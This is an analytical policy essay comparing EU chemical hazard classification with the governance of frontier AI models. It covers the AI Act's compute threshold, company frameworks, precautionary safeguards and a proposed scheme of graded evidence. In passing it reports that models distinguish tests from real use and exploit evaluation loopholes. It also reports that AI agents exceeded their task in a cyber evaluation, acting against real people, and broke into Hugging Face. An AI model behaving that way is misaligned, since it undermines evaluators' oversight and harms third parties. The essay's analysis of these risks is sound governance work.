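EU law already requires developers to apply some safeguards to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, before anyone has shown that those models are dangerous. Several companies have also done this voluntarily because their tests could not rule out a dangerous ability. Neither approach grades the evidence, so a model with a few worrying test results can get the same safeguards as one that is almost certainly dangerous.

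### What tests of a model can settle

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Before releasing one, developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do when somebody tries to bring out its full abilities. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a developer can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold, it may apply the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary activation.

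Evaluations are better at proving an ability than at proving its absence. A model that writes a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have been given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Researchers also can't run some decisive experiments, such as letting novices build a real pathogen. They use written questions, plans and harmless laboratory tasks instead, and have to judge how well these predict what would happen in a real attempt.

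Testing has also become less reliable. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Toxicologists also have trouble with rat studies, but the chemicals they study don't change their behavior because they are being tested.

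### The AI Act's presumption from computing power

The EU AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate individual models.

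A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a fragment of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. A model with half as many parameters trained on the same text would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

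The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes computing power as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It says that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only once it is on the market. Computing power is useful because developers know it in advance. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, so the duties can begin before there is a finished model to test.

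According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including with fines, took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

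A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It may use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is less capable than expected from its training. The provider has the burden of proof and, under the guidelines, should give substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

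The provider can also argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but it cannot cite safeguards as the reason. The European Commission considers that a model with good filters still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. Chemical classification works the same way. A company cannot remove a carcinogen from Category 1B by promising to keep it in a sealed tank. In both cases, safeguards matter at the next stage, when somebody decides what the company may do with the product.

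### Two meanings of "presumed"

Classifying a substance as a presumed carcinogen in CLP's Category 1B usually relies on animal tests, and the uncertainty is mainly about whether the results apply to humans. The AI Act's presumption about a model's capabilities is based on the resources used to train it and requires no test of the model.

The presumption in Category 1B also concerns a particular harm, while the one in the AI Act concerns high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model can meet this definition without being able to help anyone make a weapon. Unlike a carcinogen in Category 1B, whose classification does not depend on how harmful other substances are, a model can also stop meeting the definition as other models improve, because the European Commission does not read it as a fixed level of capability.

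The computing threshold is more like the tonnage bands that determine how much safety data REACH requires. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, and computing power is a rough guide to a model's ability. Both are easy to measure, and both mostly determine who has to investigate further. The AI Act's presumption is reasonable for that purpose because a mistaken presumption leads to unnecessary tests and paperwork, whereas mistakenly classifying a substance as a carcinogen can take a harmless product off the market.

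The threshold is still a crude way to choose which models to investigate, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, while older methods can use a lot of it on a mediocre one. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI, doubted that the threshold would stay useful. In a statement published with the chapter, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties, but that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, considering capability-based ones and making it easier to contest the presumption. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the text still set it at 10^25 as of July 2026.

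### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Code's safety chapter is more specific than Article 51 about dangerous abilities. For each major risk, such as help with cyberattacks, a company must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier above what the model has reached.

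These tiers grade severity, as the categories for acute toxicity do. Uncertainty comes in through a safety margin, which has to allow for weak testing, for improvements after the test and for safeguards that somebody might get around. Suppose that a company sets a tier at 60% success on a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 50%. If the company thinks that better instructions and tools could add 15 percentage points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier. (The numbers are invented.)

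A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable after including this margin. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a detailed justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is useful because it commits the company in advance to what would change its judgment.

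However, the safety margin only has to be "appropriate". The European Commission's text invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor, but doesn't specify how poor the data must be or which extra measures follow. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach different decisions, because one might add 15 points for weak testing and the other 5, and both could defend their choice.

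### Anthropic and OpenAI apply safeguards without a finding

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards the company had not used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had done for every earlier model.

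The policy in force at the time required Anthropic either to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or to treat it as having crossed. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic thought this was too close to its level of concern to dismiss. It tightened security against theft of the model and added classifiers that automatically block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under the lighter ASL-2 standard.

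OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the test for that level, which was whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities has two levels, "High" and the more serious "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Like the Code's tiers, these levels rank how dangerous a capability is, not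 how strong the evidence for it is.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later described planning, as a precaution, as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High in that field.

In both 2025 cases, the companies could avoid the stronger safeguards only by showing that a model was below the threshold. CLP demands less of manufacturers, since an untested substance normally stays unclassified. But the AI companies had written their own rules and could change them. A company that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability may have strong signs of it, or may just have run poor tests.

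In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards are missing. The Opus 4 decision is still a good example of activating safeguards as a precaution, but it is now a less reliable guide to what Anthropic would do.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

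On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after the evidence had become stronger, the company announced that it believed Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two criteria for this level, either of which is sufficient. The first is finding and exploiting zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Results from preliminary tests and expert assessments in early August were strong enough that the company could not rule out that this level had been reached.

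The later evidence was much more specific. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

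In assessments led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. It seems unlikely that a model without serious hacking ability could produce these results.

They still needed interpretation, because the published examples cover only a few systems and the definition doesn't specify how many count as "many". OpenAI's September summary also says the model works "without a person guiding each step", which sounds slightly weaker than the definition's "without human intervention". OpenAI may have had further evidence that it chose not to publish, but an outsider can't check whether Astra clearly met the definition or only came close enough to satisfy the company.

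The table compares what OpenAI did at each stage.

| | 7 August: Critical not ruled out | 1 September: Critical declared |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Had restarted a large training run on 28 August, but still held back some smaller ones |
| Security | Isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection against theft of the model | Kept stricter rules for the safety and security of training |
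| Monitoring | All uses of Astra as an agent inside OpenAI, including in training and tests | Extended similar monitoring to customers |
| Release | Was still testing safeguards | Planned to release Astra soon, with advanced cybersecurity work limited to a small group of testers |

Most of the restrictions on development came before OpenAI made the firm finding that Astra was Critical. By then, it had restarted the large training run and judged the safeguards good enough for release. The stronger evidence changed the official level but seems to have added few duties, much as moving a carcinogen from Category 1B to 1A changes little in EU law. This fits the company's framework, because precautionary activation had already triggered the higher level's safeguards.

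It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Critical level itself, because OpenAI might have paused less without an earlier break-in. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. On the same day, many workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity were still on hold until they could meet a tougher standard, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

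The framework also left the company a lot of freedom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the current version came out, objected that the policy did not specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, with a possible Critical model already in development, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the existing definition of Critical for its decision on 1 September.

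There are good reasons to revise a policy that dates largely from 2023, before anyone had built such a model. But a company that rewrites its rules just as they start to restrict it can also make them easier to meet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protection against misuse after release. These stages show when a safeguard applies, but not how strong the evidence of danger must be.

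### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company also sets lower alert levels for its tests, to warn it that a model might reach a threshold before the next round of testing.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold itself, but it planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards in response. Later that year, a more powerful version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google released it with additional precautions.

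A policy with alert levels comes closer to graded duties than the other company policies do, because an alert can lead to more testing before the full safeguards become necessary. But an alert level measures distance from the threshold more than the strength of the evidence. A model might set off an alert because careful tests place it just below the threshold, or because one rough test gave a high score. The company should prepare for the next model in the first case and find out what the current one can do in the second.

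### How much weight the precautions can bear

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They count these decisions among the main developments of 2025. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not recommend a particular policy.

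Precautionary activation is sensible when the safeguards are narrow. A filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous pathogens inconveniences a few biologists, while failing to block them could be disastrous. The case is less clear in cybersecurity, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

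Companies may also stop applying such precautions when they become expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

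These scores measure what the companies' policies promise, not how safely the companies behave, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the assessment. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 54%, which suggests that the criteria are demanding. Still, vague promises make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

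This vagueness matters more now that the policies are becoming part of the law. Signatories of the EU's Code must give the AI Office their frameworks, and California requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. A California developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company may therefore take on more legal risk by writing a precise framework than by writing a vague one.

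In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU's Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). Its separate Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its decisions on the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond those legal requirements.

### No common grades and no outside grader

AI companies use the phrase "cannot rule out" but have no common definition of the evidence behind it. Suppose developer A has run only one test, in which its model answered written questions about viruses better than experts did. Developer B has run three independent trials in which novices completed most steps of a harmless laboratory task with its model's help, and an outside group has repeated the result. Both could truthfully say that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, although the evidence of one is far stronger for B's model.

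CLP would distinguish between two chemicals in a similar position. Its terms "sufficient" and "limited" leave room for argument, as the formaldehyde case showed, but a committee that uses them must explain which kind of doubt remains. The AI announcements don't have to include this explanation, so a government that reads them cannot easily tell whether to fund better tests, restrict the model or prepare for an attack.

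AI models also have no equivalent of RAC. A company usually defines the threshold, designs many of the tests and decides what they show. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders makes recommendations on safeguards. Outsiders can take part, and OpenAI planned to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra. But OpenAI announced the Critical level itself, and nothing like a harmonised classification could override its judgement.

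The AI Act could provide part of this outside check. Soares reports that the Commission has been able to investigate providers and order corrective measures since August 2026. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would get access to a model for evaluation and choose independent experts. These experts could test a company's claims, but the Act has no scale of evidence for reporting the result.

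The duties don't depend on the strength of the evidence either. OpenAI's High and Critical levels have different duties, but within each level the company can apply the same safeguards to a suspected ability as to a proven one. This protects people while testing continues, but a company must then choose between accepting expensive safeguards and claiming that it has ruled out the danger. The more the safeguards cost, the more tempting that claim becomes, especially when the company makes that judgment itself.

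## What AI duties keyed to graded evidence would look like

An AI law could borrow CLP's three grades of evidence and attach different duties to each. The scheme below is an illustration, and no government or company uses it. Readers can use it to consider how much evidence would justify the burden of each duty, and where AI models differ too much from chemicals for the comparison to hold.

### An illustrative scheme

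The scheme grades the evidence that one version of a model has one dangerous ability, such as breaking into company networks without human help.

| Grade | Evidence | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Benchmark results or expert judgement | Report the evidence to a regulator and run better tests |
| Presumed | Success in realistic simulations or in controlled trials with people | Also add safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and protection against theft |
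| Known | Harm or misuse documented in the world | Also restrict release to vetted users |

This ranking of evidence follows the one for carcinogens. Documented misuse corresponds to studies of exposed workers. A realistic simulation is more like a rat experiment, because testers see the harmful effect itself, but in a substitute for what they care about. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, is less direct still. It can show that a model can exploit individual flaws, but a real attacker also has to find the flaws and combine them.

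Testers would switch off a model's safeguards before grading it, so the grade would describe the hazard. As under the AI Act, the safeguards would count only later, when the regulator checks whether the developer has met its duties.

An untested model would be labelled "not assessed" to distinguish it from one that did nothing dangerous in good tests. Buyers of unclassified chemicals cannot make that distinction. As under CLP, lowering a grade would take more evidence than raising it.

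### When a duty is worth its cost

Suppose p is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and L is the harm it would cause if it did. A duty that costs C and removes a share r of that harm has an expected benefit of p × r × L, so it is worth imposing when p is greater than C/(rL).

The figures in this table are invented. The costs and harms could be in millions of euros.

| Duty | Cost (C) | Share of harm removed (r) | Worth imposing if L = 1,000 and p is above | Worth imposing if L = 10,000 and p is above |
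|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and further testing | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Safeguards | 80 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Restricted release | 540 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

For example, the first threshold for safeguards is 80 ÷ (0.4 × 1,000) = 0.2. If there is a 15% chance that the model has the ability, safeguards prevent an expected harm of 60 but cost 80, so they are not yet worthwhile. Reporting and testing are worthwhile because they prevent an expected harm of 7.5 and cost 5.

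With L = 1,000, the thresholds fit the scheme if "suspected" means a probability of 10 to 20%, "presumed" 20 to 60%, and "known" above 60%. These ranges are an assumption, since CLP does not assign probabilities to its categories, and two experts could easily assign different probabilities based on the same simulation.

With L = 10,000, all three thresholds fall by a factor of ten. A p of 0.1 is then enough to justify restricted release, which would prevent an expected harm of 900 at a cost of 540. If L is 100, none of the three duties is worth more than it costs, even when p is 1.

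The scheme therefore has to account for severity as well as evidence. Otherwise, the law would restrict a model shown to have helped people write spam, but let anyone download one with a 10% chance of enabling a pandemic. This problem is similar to the objection that classifying ethanol ignores dose. A workable scheme would need at least two severity levels for each kind of ability, with stricter duties at the higher level for the same grade of evidence.

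The three grades may be too coarse for the most severe harms. In the table's last column, every duty is already worth imposing at the bottom of the "suspected" range. The decisions change as the probability of a dangerous ability rises from 1% to 6%, and nobody can currently measure that probability so precisely.

The thresholds also compare each duty with doing nothing, but a regulator would often have to decide whether to move from safeguards to restricted release. If the figures for restricted release include the safeguards, this step costs another 460 and removes another 50% of the harm. With L = 1,000, the step is worth taking only if p is above 0.92, which is a good reason to wait for documented harm. With L = 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.092.

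Testing is worth more than the table suggests, because a result can change what the regulator does next. Take p = 0.15 and L = 1,000 again, where neither of the two expensive duties is justified. Suppose a perfect test costs 5. It has a 15% chance of revealing the ability, in which case the regulator can restrict release for a net gain of 900 − 540 = 360. The average gain is 0.15 × 360 = 54, more than ten times the cost of the test. Real tests are far from perfect and some harm may happen before the result arrives, but testing could still be worthwhile at probabilities well below 0.1.

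### Cyber capability in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The results of these tests would count as evidence for the "presumed" grade.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated cyberattack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was responding to the attack, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

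AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be partly luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, which the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 1 December, AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

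With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate on this range starts at roughly 74%. The bigger uncertainty is how closely the range resembles a real company, much as toxicologists have to ask how closely a rat resembles a person. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences that made the task easier. The range had automated protection but no security team, a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and one security feature was off for technical reasons. But AISI thinks a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

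Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said it was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC still thought some British businesses' networks could be compromised.

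Under the illustrative scheme, GPT-6.2 Astra would have several grades at once:

| Ability | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a hardened network with no security team | Success in all 12 simulated attacks | Presumed |
| Take over the networks of some real businesses | Judgement of NCSC experts | Suspected |
| Evade a capable security team | No published test | Not assessed |

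How a regulator describes the ability it asks about matters as much as the test results. If it asked only whether the model was "dangerous in cybersecurity", it would get a confident yes, but would not learn whether a hospital with a good security team should worry.

Raising any of these grades to "known" would require documented harm, so no simulation result could do it. Some incidents had occurred by December, but most are hard to connect to a particular model.

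On 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected a cyberattack and took some of its services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence that anyone had obtained personal information, and it continued to pay benefits and pensions (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled". He did not say what the AI had done, and his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). This sounds more like an inference than the result of an investigation.

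The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which interrupted services or compromised systems. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited known weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This evidence is enough to classify AI's help with routine attacks as "known". But the public accounts do not name the models, so we cannot tell from them which developer should bear the duties.

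The clearest cases come from tests that went wrong. In July, during a cyber evaluation at AISI, agents went beyond their task and took what the institute calls "sustained action against real people". Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* identifies the models' developers. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In such cases, investigators know which model acted and can study its records, so the evidence is much better than after an anonymous attack. The models that broke into Hugging Face would merit a grade of "known", even though no criminal had misused them.

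A grade of "presumed" would require safeguards for the Astra models but not restricted release, unless the regulator assigned the ability to the higher severity level. OpenAI had already gone further in September, when it limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

Grades could also reduce the influence of publicity on legal duties. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics thought the danger was exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. On that evidence, the two models should have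 had the same grade and the same duties, whatever their developers said about them.

### How much evidence to wait for

Several American politicians and researchers have argued that AI rules should rest on demonstrated harm. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Under a strict version of this view, only documented harm could trigger duties in the illustrative scheme.

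*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) argues against such high standards, though not against evidence itself. It holds that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, fund much of the research, and find it easier to measure a model's performance than its effects on society. A government that waits for proof will therefore neglect risks that nobody has had a reason to study. The paper compares this with the debates over tobacco and climate change, in which industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

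The paper's main proposal depends on the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules restrict what a company may do, for example by banning an ingredient in food. Process rules require it to document or disclose something, such as nutrition facts on a label. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

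This is close to the lowest grade in the illustrative scheme, except that Casper and co-authors would apply process rules to all frontier models without waiting for any sign of a dangerous ability. They defend thresholds based on cost or computing power for this purpose, since a mistake has minor consequences. They have a good argument for covering all frontier models, because a duty to report suspicious results cannot work if nobody has to run the tests that would produce them. A real scheme would need a basic testing duty below the "suspected" grade.

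*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested and received after his veto, is less demanding about evidence than his own statement. It says evidence-based policy should use modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as well as observed harms, because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. It also recommends policies that generate evidence, such as third-party assessments and reports of adverse events. Thresholds should be easy to update, and lawmakers should be able to replace the metric itself if it stops working.

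Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article that called for a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal" policies. Casper and co-authors criticise that article, but both sides accept that less burdensome measures need less evidence, as the formula also implies. They could still disagree strongly about restricting the release of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Such a restriction is among the most committal AI policies, but conclusive evidence that it is needed might come only from an attack.

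*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting models by expected harm instead. Where possible, risk managers would estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In one of the memo's examples, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. The developer could then choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings the risk down to the accepted level. A regulator that did not trust developers to make this choice could prescribe the safeguards itself.

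The Oxford approach accounts for uncertainty by adding a safety buffer, which is larger when measurements are less reliable and when the potential harm is greater. This is more precise than three grades if the estimates are good. But a single figure can hide why a model is in its tier. A model might get a 3% estimate because careful trials support that number, or because experts guessed 1% and the regulator added a large buffer. More testing would help a lot in the second case and very little in the first. A separate evidence grade would keep this information.

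Caputo and colleagues suggest starting quantitative tiers with cybersecurity, partly because minor attacks on weak systems will probably come before major attacks on strong ones. If so, cybersecurity also suits a scheme that reserves its strictest duties for documented harm, because the first documented cases would serve as a warning. With biological weapons, there may be no minor cases to provide that warning. Caputo and colleagues recommend basing tiers on scenarios if the figures would be too uncertain, and on capabilities if scenarios do not work either.

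*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts models into three tiers that determine who may use them. The first is for learning models, which anyone could download, the second is for research and development models, and the third is for frontier models, restricted to vetted organisations. A model goes into the highest tier that its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose calls for. If its developer has not yet shown that it is safe, the model may go provisionally into the next tier up. This gives the developer a reason to produce evidence, much as CLP leaves it to manufacturers to show that a rat tumour is irrelevant to humans.

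Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes adjusting the Act's existing duties, such as human oversight and cybersecurity, to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk. He also points to harms that do not fit easily into a formula. The Act protects privacy and freedom from discrimination but sets no numerical limit for an acceptable loss of either. A regulator would have to choose L for these harms by political judgement, and the calculation would be no more reliable than that choice.

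Evidence can also determine duties where the harm is to the AI system itself. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) proposes obligations that grow with the evidence that a system is conscious, from documenting design decisions to an ethical review and finally full precautionary treatment. Between these thresholds, the weight given to the system's welfare rises gradually. Safeguards could work the same way, with monitoring increasing as more simulations give the same result instead of starting all at once at the "presumed" level.

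### The case against more tiers

Google objected to elaborate tiers while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Its October 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, warned that too many overlapping layers with unclear definitions would leave companies unsure of their duties. It argued that computing power and numbers of users are poor guides to risk and that performance tests would be better, but acknowledged that such tests were at an early stage. It also opposed compulsory outside testing regardless of identified risk.

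The illustrative scheme meets part of this objection, because its grades depend on tests and incidents. But it is open to the complaint about complexity. Three grades, two severity levels and five kinds of ability make 30 combinations. CLP has many more, and companies manage because each needs to look up only the entries for its own products. AI developers would have a harder time, since a general-purpose model could have an entry for every ability. Regulators could make the scheme simpler by starting with one or two abilities that have good tests, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and giving several combinations the same duties.

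Google also wanted tests to take safety measures into account, and compared such tests to crash tests for cars. The comparison is useful for judging a finished product but not for grading the hazard, because many people try to get around a model's safeguards, while drivers seldom remove their airbags. A regulator could require tests with safeguards off to set the hazard grade, and tests with safeguards on to check whether the safeguards are good enough.

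### Models that change after testing

A 1980 study of formaldehyde still describes the substance sold today, but an AI model can change within weeks. The second version of Mythos Preview changed AISI's estimate of what the best models could do, although Anthropic had not released a new model. Better tools can also make an old model more capable without altering it.

The scheme partly deals with this by grading each version rather than the product name, and by requiring a new assessment after major changes. Caputo and colleagues would classify models repeatedly, from before training until after release. A new version could also keep its predecessor's grade until tests supported a different one. CLP similarly classifies an untested dye on the evidence that related chemicals cause tumours.

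This works less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200. The original developer's tests are then a poor guide to the modified versions, and nobody can recall the copies. The regulator would have to decide whether to restrict the release of such a model before publication, when no harm can yet have been documented. It should therefore base the grade on the model without its safeguards, and treat "presumed" as strictly as "known" if the harm could be severe.

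Open models also limit how long a restriction on a closed model is useful. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that this trend does not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. If one does, restricting a comparable closed model would prevent little further harm but still impose burdens, so the regulator should lift the restriction.

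### Evidence from the company it would restrict

Developers know their models best and run most of the tests, but a worrying result can cost them money. Casper and co-authors point out that lawyers routinely advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may be used against them in court. If a higher grade also brought expensive duties, developers would have another reason not to look closely for dangers.

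AI would therefore need an equivalent of harmonised classification, which overrides a company's own classification. Public institutes can already do some of the testing. For instance, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on an exploit-development benchmark. A high score on that benchmark could, on its own, support a grade of "suspected".

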